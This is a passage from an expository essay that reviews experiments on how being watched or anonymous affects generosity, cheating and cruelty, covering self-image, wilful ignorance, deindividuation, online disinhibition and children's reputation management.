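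Without payment, only the kind people donate, so observers put a donor's kindness at 4 and everyone else's at 0. A kind person who donates gets 4 − 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 0.2, slightly better than staying at home. When the town offers a payment worth 6 to those who want money, these 20 people start donating. If the kind people carried on, they would make up only two thirds of donors, and observers would put the average donor's kindness at 2.67. A kind person would then get 4 − 5 + 0.3 × 2.67 = −0.2, so the kind people stop and donations fall from 40 to 20. The remaining donors look less kind than the people who don't donate, but the payment makes up for it.

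If nobody can see who donates, the same payment has the opposite effect and raises donations from 0 to 20. Kind people get 4 − 5 = −1 from donating, so they stay at home whether or not the town pays, but the payment still attracts the 20 people who want money.

In the full model, payment reduces contributions only within a certain range, and a large enough payment increases them. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of women and 28% of men were willing. An offer of about $7 reduced the women's share to 30%, while the men's rose to 37%, which could be due to chance. When people could pass the money on to a cancer charity, 53% of women and 33% of men were willing. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women care more than men about being seen as caring, and about seeing themselves that way. That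 would explain the pattern, but the experiment doesn't show which of the two concerns mattered.

A 2009 experiment varied both payment and visibility. For up to five minutes, 161 Princeton students could earn money for a charity by pressing two keys in turn. The first 200 pairs of presses earned a cent each, and later ones earned less. Some students worked in private. Others knew that they would have to tell everyone in the room how much they had raised and whether they had also earned money for themselves. Students who expected their fellow students to approve of the charity pressed this many pairs on average:

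| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Charity receives money | 548 | 822 |
| Charity and student each receive money | 740 | 702 |

Payment increased private effort by about a third. It had no clear effect in public, where the fall from 822 to 702 pairs could be due to chance. The experiment supports the prediction that payment works less well when others are watching, but doesn't show that payment makes people do less overall. Exhaustion doesn't explain the result, because another group of students, who were paid well for speed, averaged 1,290 pairs. A wish to show off speed doesn't explain it either, because an audience did not increase unpaid effort for an unpopular charity. A follow-up with exercise bikes in a university gym found a similar but weaker pattern, although the researchers did not assign payment at random.

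If some people want admiration much more than others do, greater publicity also makes observers more likely to suspect that a good deed was done for show. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that public praise, like money, has limits as an incentive.

### What remains when visibility falls to zero

When x is zero, the image term disappears from the formula, and people contribute only if they value the cause or the payment enough to make contributing worthwhile. Bénabou and Tirole mention a Swiss reform that let citizens vote by post, which made voting easier but meant neighbours could no longer see who went to the polls. Turnout did not rise overall, and in small communes it fell. If people voted only from a sense of duty, making it easier should have increased turnout.

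The Princeton students who worked in private pressed two thirds as many pairs as those who worked in public without payment. They may simply have cared about the charity, but Bénabou and Tirole offer a second reading of their formula, in which the observer is the same person at a later time. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they partly judge their character by their past actions. In this reading, x is the chance that a person will forget his original motives and have only the deed to judge himself by. This gives him a reason to give today, because he will later take the gift as evidence that he is generous.

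Economists use the term self-signalling for acting so as to give oneself evidence of being a good person. This can change a person's opinion of himself only if he doesn't fully know his own motives. One explanation is that he forgets them. Bodner and Prelec offer another, in which a person has two selves at the same moment, one that acts and one that learns about his character from the action.

Surveys suggest that people hold flattering views of their own motives. Bénabou and Tirole describe an anonymous survey of about 1,300 people, who said that when choosing a car they cared a great deal about the environment and very little about status. They said their neighbours had roughly the opposite priorities. Car dealers' answers fell between the two.

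*Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) uses a simpler version of the model to show how a deed's effect on a person's image depends on how many others do it. Few people give a kidney to a stranger, so donors earn honour and nobody looks bad for not donating. Nearly everyone refrains from mistreating their children, so refraining earns no honour, but mistreating them brings great shame. The pressure is usually weakest when both choices are common, because observers can infer little about a person from either. The same reasoning applies to private pride and shame.

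An internalised norm should hold however many others break it, but someone guarding a self-image should find it easier to drop litter on an empty beach if she believes that plenty of decent people do so. Some of the people whose obedience depended on others in Gächter's traffic-light experiments may have been protecting a self-image.

*Laws and Norms* also describes a study of local tax evasion in England and Wales. Evasion rose from about 3% to about 15% under an unpopular poll tax that lasted from 1990 to 1993. Evasion was still above its old level in 2009, long after the government had gone back to taxing property. One explanation is that people could infer less about someone from tax evasion once it was more common. But some people may have learned that they could get away with it.

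### When chance can take the blame

Researchers can separate social image from self-image by hiding the reason for an outcome from other people but not from the person responsible. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) did this in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, with an experiment that also tested their explanation of why so many people give exactly half in dictator games.

A dislike of inequality doesn't easily explain why people give exactly half. Suppose that a dictator with $20 cares about both money and fairness, and is about to give $10. If she gives $9.90 instead, the division is hardly less fair, but she is ten cents richer, so she should give a little less than half. Andreoni and Bernheim add a second motive, a wish to look fair. People who care about fairness give more to distinguish themselves from those who care less. This works up to $10, because each extra dollar makes the division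 more equal and so hurts a fair-minded person less than a selfish one. Beyond $10, each extra dollar makes the division less equal, so giving more is no longer a sign of fairness. Everyone who is fair-minded enough therefore gives exactly $10.

The same theory explains why few dictators give slightly less than half. Giving $9 instead of $10 saves a dollar but groups the giver with less fair people.

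In the experiment, one student in each pair at the University of Wisconsin, the dictator, divided $20 between the two, knowing that everyone in the room would see each pair's outcome at the end. Sometimes the division was left to chance instead. In one condition, with 29 dictators, the recipient then got either $1 or $19. Onlookers knew how often this happened, but could not tell whether a given outcome was due to chance or the dictator. Dictators chose only after learning that the decision was theirs.

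When the split was never left to chance, 69% of dictators gave half and only one gave $1. When it was left to chance three times in four, 34% chose to give half and 48% chose to give $1. In a second condition, where a chance split left the recipient with either nothing or everything, more dictators chose to give nothing as the odds of a chance split rose.

A dictator who wanted only money would have given nothing, so those who gave $1 seem to have paid a dollar for an outcome they could blame on chance. The dictators themselves knew chance had not intervened, so concern for self-image alone can't easily explain why they became less generous. The theory also explains why some people pay a dollar to leave a dictator game before the recipient hears of it.

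As with Franzen and Pointner's die, a rule that often produces a $1 gift may make such a gift seem more acceptable. The share of dictators who gave nothing fell from 17% to 10% in this condition, which suggests that the excuse for giving $1 attracted selfish people as well as fair ones. The third who still gave half may also have cared what their audience thought, because chance never produced an equal split and anyone who gave $10 still got full credit for it.

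### Choosing not to know

Kuang, Dana and Weber (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, let dictators hide the consequences of a choice from themselves. Each dictator chose between two options, A and B. There were two equally likely versions of the game:

| Option | Dictator receives | Recipient receives in version 1 | Recipient receives in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

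In version 1, the dictator can choose option B, giving up a dollar so that the recipient gets four more. In version 2, option A is better for both. When dictators knew they were playing version 1, 74% chose B. A second group of dictators did not know which version they were playing, but could find out at no cost by clicking a button. About 44% of this group never clicked. Among all those in the group who were playing version 1, whether or not they clicked, only 38% chose B.

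Someone who cares about the recipient should click to see the payoffs. A dictator who looks and then picks the fairer option earns $5.50 on average, and the recipient always gets $5. A dictator who takes A without looking earns $6, and the recipient gets $3 on average. Looking and choosing fairly therefore costs the dictator an average of 50 cents and gives the recipient $2 more. Most dictators gave up money at that rate when they could see the payoffs. Kuang and colleagues conclude that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to themselves or to others.

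To test whether the original finding depended on being observed, Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure. Dictators who avoided the information now had little reason to worry about what anyone else would think, but the results confirmed the finding.

Self-signalling explains why ignorance might help. A dictator who knowingly takes A in version 1 learns that he would cost a stranger $4 to gain $1 for himself. If he never looks, he learns only that he didn't check. That is still evidence that he is selfish, but it is weaker because a lazy or hurried person might not check either.

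An imagined audience could have a similar effect. An approval seeker may picture his mother asking whether he knew what would happen, and want to be able to say no. Adam Smith, whom Bénabou and Tirole quote on self-image, thought people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. If Smith was right, protecting a self-image and pleasing an imagined audience may often be the same thing.

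### Who really uses ignorance as an excuse?

Much of what looks like wilful ignorance may be inertia, because doing nothing is easier than clicking. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014), 45% of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to see the payoffs. The share fell to 25% when they had to click either way, and to 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. But self-signalling also predicts a fall, because people who click to stay ignorant can hardly tell themselves that they forgot to look.

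Grossman and Joël van der Weele later found that many people looked up the recipient's payoff after deciding but not before, and that some would pay to stay ignorant. Laziness doesn't explain either result well, since looking afterwards takes just as much effort. In another experiment, dictators chose among advisers who knew how each option affected others, and about a quarter of the dictators sought out advisers who would withhold this information.

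Entirely selfish people also have no reason to look, since they would choose A in either version. They may not be protecting any image. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) can be used to estimate how many people are like this. It combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone received it.

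If the participants who looked at the consequences behaved as they would have anyway, the whole drop in generosity came from the 40 in 100 who didn't look. About 16 of those 40 would have been generous if they had known the consequences, and the other 24 would have been selfish either way. On this estimate, ignorance changes the behavior of about one participant in six. Some of those 16 may have been inattentive, so the number who use ignorance as an excuse is probably smaller. The effect is less than half the size of the 36-point drop in the original experiment, where the key comparison involved only 35 dictators. Results vary a good deal between experiments, and in one close variant 78% of dictators chose to look.

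If people avoid information to protect their self-image, moral pressure could make them avoid it more. Vu suggests that charities and companies should make the ethical choice the default or encourage people to feel good about helping, instead of making them feel guilty. She adds that researchers still need to test this more systematically.

### Comparing the two images directly

Philip Grossman, an economist who was not involved in the experiments above, has tried to measure both motives in charitable giving. In *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me*, Grossman and Levy (2024) gave 960 people online $2 each and set aside another $2 for a charity of each person's choice. For each dollar a participant gave, the researchers reduced their own contribution by a dollar. The charity therefore received $2 however much the participant gave, so giving could not help it. Participants had to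 pass a test of these rules before continuing.

One group made the decision beside a grey circle. A second saw a looped video of real eyes looking at them and down at the keyboard. A third saw the eyes but could switch them off first.

| On the screen | Gave something | Mean gift |
|---|---|---|
| Grey circle | 52% | 25 cents |
| Moving eyes | 57% | 33 cents |
| Moving eyes, with an off switch | 57% | 34 cents |

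The difference in how many people gave could be due to chance. Grossman and Levy attribute the 25 cents to self-image and the extra eight or nine cents to social image, and conclude that people give mainly to look good to themselves.

The experiment shows that about half of people will make a gift that benefits no charity even when their identity is hidden, but it is much less convincing as a comparison of the two motives. Participants knew that the eyes belonged to a recording, and most other studies have found that pictures of eyes have little effect on giving. Real observers might have added far more than eight cents. The effect of the eyes is also uncertain, because the comparisons between pairs of groups were statistically significant but a test of all three groups together just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.055).

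Another reason for doubt is that the 59% of people in the third group who turned the eyes off still gave 33 cents on average, almost the same as the 34 cents from those who left them on. Grossman and Levy suggest that the effect of the eyes persists once people have seen them. The eyes may also have made people think about giving without making them feel watched.

The 25 cents may not all come from self-image either. Grossman and Levy reach that figure by ruling out concern for the charity and assuming that participants did not feel observed. But people may also give out of habit, because they follow a rule of giving when asked, or because they think the researchers expect it. Someone following an internalised norm and someone protecting their self-image would both have given in front of the grey circle.

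People who said their religion was unimportant to them were about 30 percentage points less likely to give than those who were neutral about its importance, but people who said it was very important gave no more often than the neutral group. Grossman and Levy suggest that religious people may feel that God is always watching. If that explained the difference, one would expect the people who said their religion was very important to give more often than the neutral group.

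A more promising approach is to make self-image matter more without changing the audience. Some researchers have shown people a live webcam picture of themselves, which works much like a mirror. Grossman and Levy also describe an experiment on a website selling opera tickets, which asked customers at checkout to give to disadvantaged children. In one version, people who didn't donate could tick a box to say that they had already given or another to say "No, thank you". More people donated in this version, and the average gift was larger. No other customer could see which box they ticked, but people find it harder to overlook their own refusal when they have to state it. The boxes may also simply have made customers notice a request they would otherwise have scrolled past.

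## Do crowds and online anonymity make people behave worse?

People's wish to see themselves as good can restrain them only while they are paying attention to what they do. According to an old theory, crowds remove both this attention and the fear of being identified. In *The Crowd* (1895), the French writer Gustave Le Bon argued that a person's conscious personality fades in a crowd and an unconscious group mind takes over. He also thought that people in larger crowds feel more certain of going unpunished, according to the review *Deindividuation* (Vilanova, Beria and colleagues, 2017).

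Festinger, Pepitone and Newcomb tested the idea in the laboratory in 1952 and coined the word deindividuation for losing the sense of being an identifiable individual. They had groups of Michigan students read a made-up claim that most people deeply resent their parents, then discuss their feelings about their own parents. The groups that criticized their parents most were also worse at remembering who had said what. This was only a correlation, and a heated discussion might produce both results.

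### Hoods and electric shocks

In 1969 Philip Zimbardo put female students into groups of four. Half the groups wore hoods and oversized coats in a dimly lit room, and nobody used their names. The others wore large name tags, and the experimenters greeted them by name. Each student heard an interview with a stranger who came across as either kind or selfish, and then gave that stranger what she believed were electric shocks.

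The hooded students gave longer shocks than the students with name tags. Only the students with name tags varied the length according to what they thought of the stranger. Zimbardo took this as a sign that deindividuated people stop responding to the details of a situation.

When Zimbardo repeated the experiment with Belgian soldiers, the result was reversed, and the soldiers in hoods gave the shortest shocks. He suggested that the hoods made the soldiers, who sat alone in cubicles, feel isolated and self-conscious, whereas they were used to wearing uniforms and name tags. That may be right, but he proposed it after seeing the result.

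### Halloween in Seattle

Diener, Beaman and colleagues (1976) studied real misconduct in *Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters*. On Halloween, 1,352 children called at 27 homes in Seattle, where a woman told them to take one sweet each and said she had to go back to work in another room. A bowl of coins sat beside the sweets. An observer behind a decorated screen recorded who took extra sweets or money.

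In some homes the woman asked each child's name and address and repeated them aloud. In others she let the children stay anonymous behind their costumes. The percentages who stole were:

| | Alone | In a group | First child in a group to reach the bowls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave name and address | 7.5% | 20.8% | 23.1% |
| Anonymous | 21.4% | 57.2% | 57.7% |

Only 82 children came alone, so the difference between 7.5% (three children) and 21.4% (nine) could be due to chance. In groups, anonymity had a large effect, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.37. That is more than twice the average effect of being observed that Bradley and colleagues found. But children who had given their addresses may have feared punishment at home as well as disapproval.

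Children in groups stole more than children who came alone, even though more people were watching them. This was true whether or not they had given their names. Diener and colleagues suggest that a child might have been trying to impress the others. Adults had the opposite effect, and only 8.3% of children stole when a parent was in the room. However, the researchers did not assign children to come alone or in groups, and children who go out with friends may differ from those who don't.

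Copying explains some of the stealing in groups. When the first child in an anonymous group stole, at least one other child followed in 83% of cases. When the first child took a single sweet, nobody else stole in 89% of anonymous groups, almost the same as the 91% in groups that had given their names. Friends may resemble one another, so this doesn't prove the first child influenced the rest, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that anonymity simply removes restraint.

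In some homes the woman also said that she would hold the smallest child responsible for any missing sweets. In these homes, 80% of the children stole when she knew nobody's name, compared with 27.3% when she knew only the smallest child's name. The other children were still anonymous in the second case, so they may have held back to keep a friend out of trouble.

### A mirror instead of a witness

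If people misbehave in groups because they become less self-aware, a mirror should improve their behavior even though it adds no witness. Beaman and colleagues tested this on trick-or-treaters in 1979. According to the psychology blogger jdt, 9% of children took extra sweets when they had given their names and faced a mirror. But in the earlier study, 7.5% of named children stole when alone and 20.8% did in groups, all without a mirror, so the 9% does not show how much the mirror contributed.

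In a 1976 experiment by Diener and Wallbom, students had five minutes to work on a test, but the experimenter stayed away for ten. Anyone who kept working after the first five was cheating. Some students sat facing a mirror and listened to a recording of their own voice. Others had the mirror turned away and heard strangers' voices. Vilanova and colleagues report that 7% of the first group cheated, compared with 71% of the second.

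This fits the idea that people behave better when they have to face what they are doing, as self-signalling would also predict. However, a student in front of a mirror may suspect that someone is behind it, and in this experiment a researcher was watching through two-way glass.

Prentice-Dunn and Rogers argued in 1982 that two separate processes can make people behave worse. People who can't be held accountable may calculate that they will get away with something, which is ordinary reputation management or fear of punishment. People absorbed in loud music and group activity may stop comparing their behaviour with their own standards. Prentice-Dunn and Rogers called only this second process deindividuation. In an experiment with 48 male students, both conditions led participants to give stronger shocks.

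### From lost restraint to local norms

Zimbardo's hoods hid his participants' faces, but they may also have suggested a role. Johnson and Downing tested this in 1979 by randomly assigning participants to wear nurses' uniforms or robes like those of the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist group. Some saw photographs of themselves in costume, labelled with their names and the shock levels they had chosen. Others remained anonymous.

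Johnson and Downing found that people dressed as nurses gave weaker shocks than people in robes. They concluded that anonymity makes people more responsive to situational cues about what is appropriate, whether those cues encourage care or cruelty.

*Deindividuation and antinormative behavior* (Postmes and Spears, 1998) combined 60 studies. Anonymity within a group, larger groups and reduced attention to oneself had only small and inconsistent effects on misconduct. Anonymity to people outside the group had a more consistent effect. The strongest pattern was that people in these conditions followed the norms of their immediate situation more closely, whether or not those matched society's general norms.

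These results supported the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE). Spears and Postmes (2013) explain in *Group Identity, Social Influence and Collective Action Online* that people have group identities as well as personal ones. A woman at a football match may think of herself mainly as a supporter of her team. If she can't easily tell the other supporters apart, their differences matter less to her and the group's norms matter more. She still has a sense of who she is, but she now shares it with the other supporters.

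The model also covers deliberate concealment. People who are anonymous to an outside authority can do things that their group accepts and the authority would punish. The predictions differ from those of the older theory as follows:

| Situation | If anonymity removes restraint | If the social identity model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous in a group that values kindness | Worse behaviour | Kinder behaviour |
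| Anonymous in a group that values cruelty | Worse behaviour | Crueller behaviour |
| Anonymous, but thinking of oneself as an individual | Worse behaviour | No increase in conformity to the group |
| Hidden from an authority that forbids some of the group's customs | More misconduct of every kind | More of the forbidden acts the group accepts, but no more of those it rejects |

Reicher and Levine tested the last prediction in 1994. Students were more willing to endorse acts that other students accepted but staff would punish, such as copying from another student's essay, when they believed that staff could not identify them. Anonymity did not make them endorse cheating in an exam, which other students also rejected. The students only said what they would do, which is easier than doing it, but the pattern is much more selective than a general loss of restraint.

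Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2001) tested the first prediction in *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication*. Groups did a word puzzle that drew their attention to either efficiency or care for others, then discussed by computer how a hospital should deal with a problem. The anonymous groups favoured whichever value the puzzle had suggested, but groups whose members could see portraits of one another did not. In a second experiment, only two members of each group of four did a puzzle about efficiency, and their emphasis on efficiency spread to the other two, mainly in anonymous groups.

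### Is following the group a way to win its approval?

People who conform in order to be liked should conform less when nobody can give them credit for it. The social identity model instead predicts that anonymity increases conformity among people who already identify with the group. Huang and Li (2016), in *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*, combined 23 results from 13 articles and found an average correlation of 0.16 between anonymity and conformity. If half of all participants followed the group's norm, a correlation of that size would mean that 58 of 100 anonymous people followed it, compared with 42 of 100 identifiable people.

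| What anonymity meant in the study | Average r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Members could not see pictures of one another | 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.48 |
| Members sat in separate rooms | 0.05 | −0.19 to 0.29 |
| Members knew no personal details about one another | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.12 |

The effect was also larger when participants knew of a rival group (0.22) than when they didn't (0.10). Individual results ranged from −0.41 to 0.76, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

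These studies are weaker evidence against reputation management than they seem. Hiding people's faces does not hide what they write, so they may still want the rest of the group to like their messages. Many of the studies also measured opinions in a discussion, where people give up nothing by conforming. Even so, a simple wish for credit can't easily explain why hiding faces would increase conformity.

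Spears (2021) notes in *Social Influence and Group Identity* that anonymity strengthens a group's influence only if people are already thinking of themselves as members. In a 1990 experiment, psychology students in separate rooms moved towards the opinions they believed were typical of psychology students when the instructions emphasised their shared subject, but away from those opinions when the instructions emphasised personality differences. Spears adds that people who identify only weakly with a group may feel freer to ignore its norms when nobody can hold them to account.

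People who follow a group norm without expecting credit can look as if they have internalised it, but they may follow it only as long as they think of themselves as members. For example, someone who is generous in an anonymous online community may be less generous after logging off.

Some results are also hard to explain with the model. In a year-long course in Israel that put Jewish and Arab students in mixed online groups, prejudice fell on both sides, as researchers using the model had predicted. But students who identified more with their new group did not end up less prejudiced than the rest, so identifying with the group does not seem to explain the improvement.

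### Disinhibition on the internet

Psychologists who study the internet often start from Suler (2004), who describes in *The online disinhibition effect* how people reveal more about themselves, or act out more, than they would in person. He names six causes:

- Dissociative anonymity lets people treat what they do online as separate from who they are.
- Invisibility means that nobody sees their face or frown.
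- Asynchronicity is the delay before a reply, which spares them an immediate reaction.
- Solipsistic introjection is the sense that another person's messages are a voice in one's own head.
- Dissociative imagination is the feeling that the online world is a kind of game.
- Minimisation of authority is the loss of the signs of status that make people cautious.

According to AURA Lab's *Online Disinhibition Effect*, Suler distinguishes a toxic form, such as rudeness and hostility, from a benign one, in which people share their troubles, show kindness or ask for help more freely. Being seen can prevent good behavior too, as when someone is too ashamed to tell a friend about his drinking but tells strangers online.

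Suler also thinks that anonymous people shift to another set of feelings and thoughts that is just as much part of them, and he rejects the idea that anonymity reveals a "true self". Glaucon's argument depends on that idea, since it takes the man wearing the ring to be showing what he was like all along.

Suler's list does not rank the causes by importance. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012) compared three possible causes in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*. Pairs of people in separate rooms chatted by computer. Some exchanged identifying details, some could see their partner's body from the side through a webcam, and some had close-up cameras that let them keep nearly constant eye contact.

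Eye contact made the most difference. According to Scientific American, people were twice as likely to be hostile when their eyes were hidden, and rarely made threats when they could look into each other's eyes, even if they were otherwise anonymous. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak suggest that earlier studies defined anonymity too broadly and attributed to it effects that came from a lack of eye contact.

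This does not support the claim that pictures of eyes improve behaviour, because the eyes on these screens belonged to a real person who was reacting to the conversation. People may have been kinder because they felt watched, or because they could see that they were hurting someone, which could matter even to people who did not care about approval.

Online groups also differ in what they encourage. Vilanova and colleagues describe a representative survey of teenage gamers in Singapore, which found that those who played more often with people they knew only online also cheated more. Involvement in gaming communities accounted for part of this link. About 70% of the players cheated at least occasionally, so cheating was normal among them. By contrast, Spears reports a study of an online knowledge-sharing community in which people who felt more anonymous were more inclined to return help and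 follow the community's helpful norms. Both findings are correlations, but they point in opposite directions, as the social identity model predicts.

### Do real names make people civil?

If anonymity were the main cause of online abuse, requiring real names should reduce it. In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012, finding no clear evidence that illegal posts had decreased. Users could still post under nicknames, so the law made them identifiable to websites and the authorities, but not to one another. Such a law might deter posts that could lead to prosecution but do little about legal abuse that other users enjoy.

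Comments under people's real names offer a more direct test. In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) studied online firestorms, which are sudden waves of outrage against a company, politician or other public target. They analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German platform over three years and found that commenters who gave their names during firestorms were more aggressive than anonymous ones.

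Rost and colleagues explain this by treating the attacks as attempts to enforce social norms. A man who thinks he is defending fairness against a corrupt politician has no reason to feel ashamed of his anger, and using his name may make his complaint more credible. The difference was larger when commenters stood to gain personally and when they cared strongly about the issue.

However, the commenters chose whether to give their names. Angrier people may be more willing to sign, and if so, forcing the others to use their names would not make them angrier. The petitions therefore don't show that a real-name rule would increase abuse, but many people are willing to be abusive under their own names, and such a rule would have little effect on them.

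### When the audience approves of cruelty

Being seen encourages people who want approval to do whatever they think their audience approves of. In most of the experiments on generosity, the audience was a researcher or a group of students who could be expected to admire a gift, but a gang, a mob or an angry comment section may approve of cruelty.

An audience can also encourage people to show their loyalty to a group. Klein, Spears and Reicher argue in *Social Identity Performance* that people display a group's norms in front of others partly to confirm that they belong and partly to persuade others to act. Harsh words about a common enemy can serve both purposes.

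The psychologist Leon Mann studied newspaper reports from 1964 to 1979 of people threatening suicide in public, and found that in some cases onlookers urged the person to jump. According to the Association for Psychological Science, he used these cases to show how being in a crowd can lead people to behave offensively and even violently. Strangers at the back of a crowd are nearly anonymous to the police, but the people around them can hear what they shout and may laugh or join in. Newspapers are more likely to report such cruelty than a crowd that waits quietly, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common it is.

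Making people identifiable can still do a lot of good when the audience wants them to behave well. In *Personal responsibility and altruism in children*, researchers asked 177 trick-or-treaters, in groups of two to five, to donate some of their sweets to children in hospital. Groups were more likely to give, and gave more, when the researchers made particular children responsible for the donation. The Seattle children who stole in front of their friends were similar to these children, but they stole after the adult had left the room.

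Someone who wants approval may therefore behave better or worse in public than in private. A boy may mock an unpopular classmate while his friends are listening and apologise to her once they have gone. If he has internalised a norm against cruelty, or pictures his grandmother's reaction, he will behave better in private. If he cares only about what his friends think, he has no reason to apologise, though he may stop mocking her because there is nobody left to impress.

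## How do children come to behave when no adult is watching?

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal with seemingly no risk of being caught. In one classroom test, they secretly copied the children's answers, gave the papers back with an answer key, asked the children to mark their own work, and then compared the marked papers with the copies. In other tests, children could exaggerate their athletic scores or keep coins they had used in a puzzle.

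Hartshorne and May reported in *Studies in Deceit* (1928) that most children cheated in some situations but not in others. The average correlation between different tests was only about 0.23. If half of all children cheat on each of two tests, that correlation means about 62% of those who cheat on the first also cheat on the second, compared with 38% of those who don't cheat on the first. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a set of habits tied to particular situations rather than a single trait.

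Later researchers objected that one test is a poor measure of any child, because tiredness, luck and the difficulty of the questions all affect the result. Averaging over several tests removes much of this noise. If single tests correlate at r, two averages of k tests each should correlate at

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If the correlation between single tests is 0.23, two averages of ten tests each would correlate at about 0.75. In *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963), Roger Burton re-examined the original scores from the six most reliable tests and found that one general tendency could account for about 40% of the variation. The figure would have been about 17% if the six tests had nothing in common. It is therefore hard to predict whether a child will cheat on a particular afternoon, but much easier to predict how often she will cheat over a year.

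### When children start to care how they look

Toddlers help people before they seem to care who notices. Shen, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation Management and Psychological Mechanisms in Children's Prosocial Behavior*, review experiments in which 18-month-olds helped as much when the person they were helping was absent as when that person was present. Two-year-olds are equally pleased whether they or someone else helps, but five-year-olds are happier when they help, and happier still if a bystander is there.

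Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, tested 96 five-year-olds. Some received four stickers for a sheet with five spaces, and they could take the missing one from a sheet meant for another child. They took it in 24% of trials when alone and 4% when a child they didn't know was watching. Others received a spare sticker, which they could keep or leave for the next child. They left it in 11% of trials when alone and 28% when watched.

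The watcher was another child, only about a year older than the children being watched, so fear of an adult probably doesn't explain their good behavior. The evidence on sharing is weak. Engelmann and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.04 for taking the sticker and 0.14 for sharing.

They also tested 14 chimpanzees, who could pull a rope to move food into or out of a groupmate's reach. The chimpanzees behaved almost identically whether or not a high-ranking male was watching. But they gained nothing by moving the food out of reach, so they had less reason to misbehave than the children did. Concern for an audience may still not be uniquely human, since researchers have seen capuchin monkeys and cleaner fish change their behaviour in front of others.

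Five-year-olds also notice what an audience can find out. In *Young Children Are More Generous When Others Are Aware of Their Actions* (Leimgruber, Shaw and colleagues, 2012), 32 children chose whether a classmate would receive one sticker or four. Their own share was the same either way. Sometimes a screen hid the chooser and the options from the classmate, and sometimes the stickers were in opaque containers. The percentages of generous choices were:

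| | Clear containers | Opaque containers |
|---|---|---|
| Classmate could see the chooser | 67% | 30% |
| Screen in the way | 30% | 14% |

A child who chose at random would have been generous half the time, so the hidden children were choosing to give less even though they lost nothing by being generous. Leimgruber and colleagues suggest that the children may have wanted to beat their classmates, because the experimenters had called the task a game and said that stickers were worth points towards a prize. The low figures may therefore reflect rivalry more than indifference. *The Effect of Direct and Indirect Monitoring on Generosity Among Preschoolers* (Fujii, Takagishi and colleagues, 2015) found that five-year-olds in Japan gave more when an experimenter watched them, but not when they saw a picture of eyes.

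### Telling people about a good deed

A good deed that nobody saw can still improve a child's reputation if the child mentions it. In *Children are eager to take credit for prosocial acts*, Katz, Kushnir and Tomasello (2023) had four-year-olds put away paper scraps while a puppet named Doggie napped. The experimenter told some children that they were helping Doggie and others that they were moving the papers out of the way. When Doggie woke up and asked how things were going, the children who thought they had helped him were quicker to tell him what they had done. They were also more likely to object when another puppet gave Doggie the credit. In a second experiment, children were more eager for credit when the cleaning was harder.

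By about five, some children claim credit they haven't earned. *Being honest won't pay* (2025) describes an experiment in which five-year-olds kept most of their stickers and then exaggerated to another child how many they had shared. Five-year-olds don't yet predict that other people will tell such lies, but seven-year-olds are beginning to.

This makes the experiments on private giving harder to interpret. A child who shares while alone may be looking forward to telling her mother, and a child who keeps everything may plan to lie about it.

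### Looking fair without being fair

*Children Develop a Veil of Fairness* (Shaw, Montinari and colleagues, 2012) separated being fair from looking fair. In the first experiment, each participant, aged six to eight, had two erasers, and so did an absent child. The experimenter then offered to give the participant a third eraser or throw it away. When everyone's erasers were in plain view, 80% of children chose to have it thrown away.

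In another group, a second adult secretly gave the child an extra eraser while the experimenter was out of the room. The experimenter believed that the child had one eraser and the absent child had two, so accepting another would appear to make the shares equal. Only 25% of this group had the offered eraser thrown away. The adult's "shh" might have encouraged them to be sneaky, so Shaw and colleagues ran a second experiment without secret gifts. They put the erasers in envelopes, which let children hope that the experimenter had forgotten how many there were. The share who turned down the extra eraser fell from 85% to 45%.

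Each group had only 20 children. Accepting the eraser took nothing from anyone, because it would otherwise have gone in the bin. A child who accepted it may have thought the waste was silly and the rule was mainly for show.

In a third experiment, 566 Italian children could either take the better of two pencils and leave the other for someone else, or toss a coin in private and report who had won. Only 37% of the six- to eight-year-olds chose the coin, compared with 53% of those aged nine to eleven. But among children who tossed it, 62% said they had won, and this share hardly changed with age.

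The formula for estimating lies from private coin tosses implies that about a quarter of the children who lost the toss lied, similar to the share among the mostly adult participants in Abeler's pooled studies. The other three quarters admitted losing when they could safely have lied. About 79% of the younger group and 75% of the older group ended up with the better pencil, counting both the children who tossed the coin and those who simply chose. The older children used a fair procedure much more often, but the outcome was only slightly fairer.

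Harvard later found that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators explain who handled their data, her co-authors on this paper state that she did not collect or analyse the data for any of these experiments.

### Living up to a good name

Good and Shaw (2022) point out that a child who behaves better in front of others may only want to avoid punishment or earn a reward. They contrast this with experiments in which an adult told some preschoolers that their classmates considered them good kids, then left them alone with a guessing game that cheating would help them win. In three studies with 361 children, five-year-olds who had been told this cheated less than those who hadn't.

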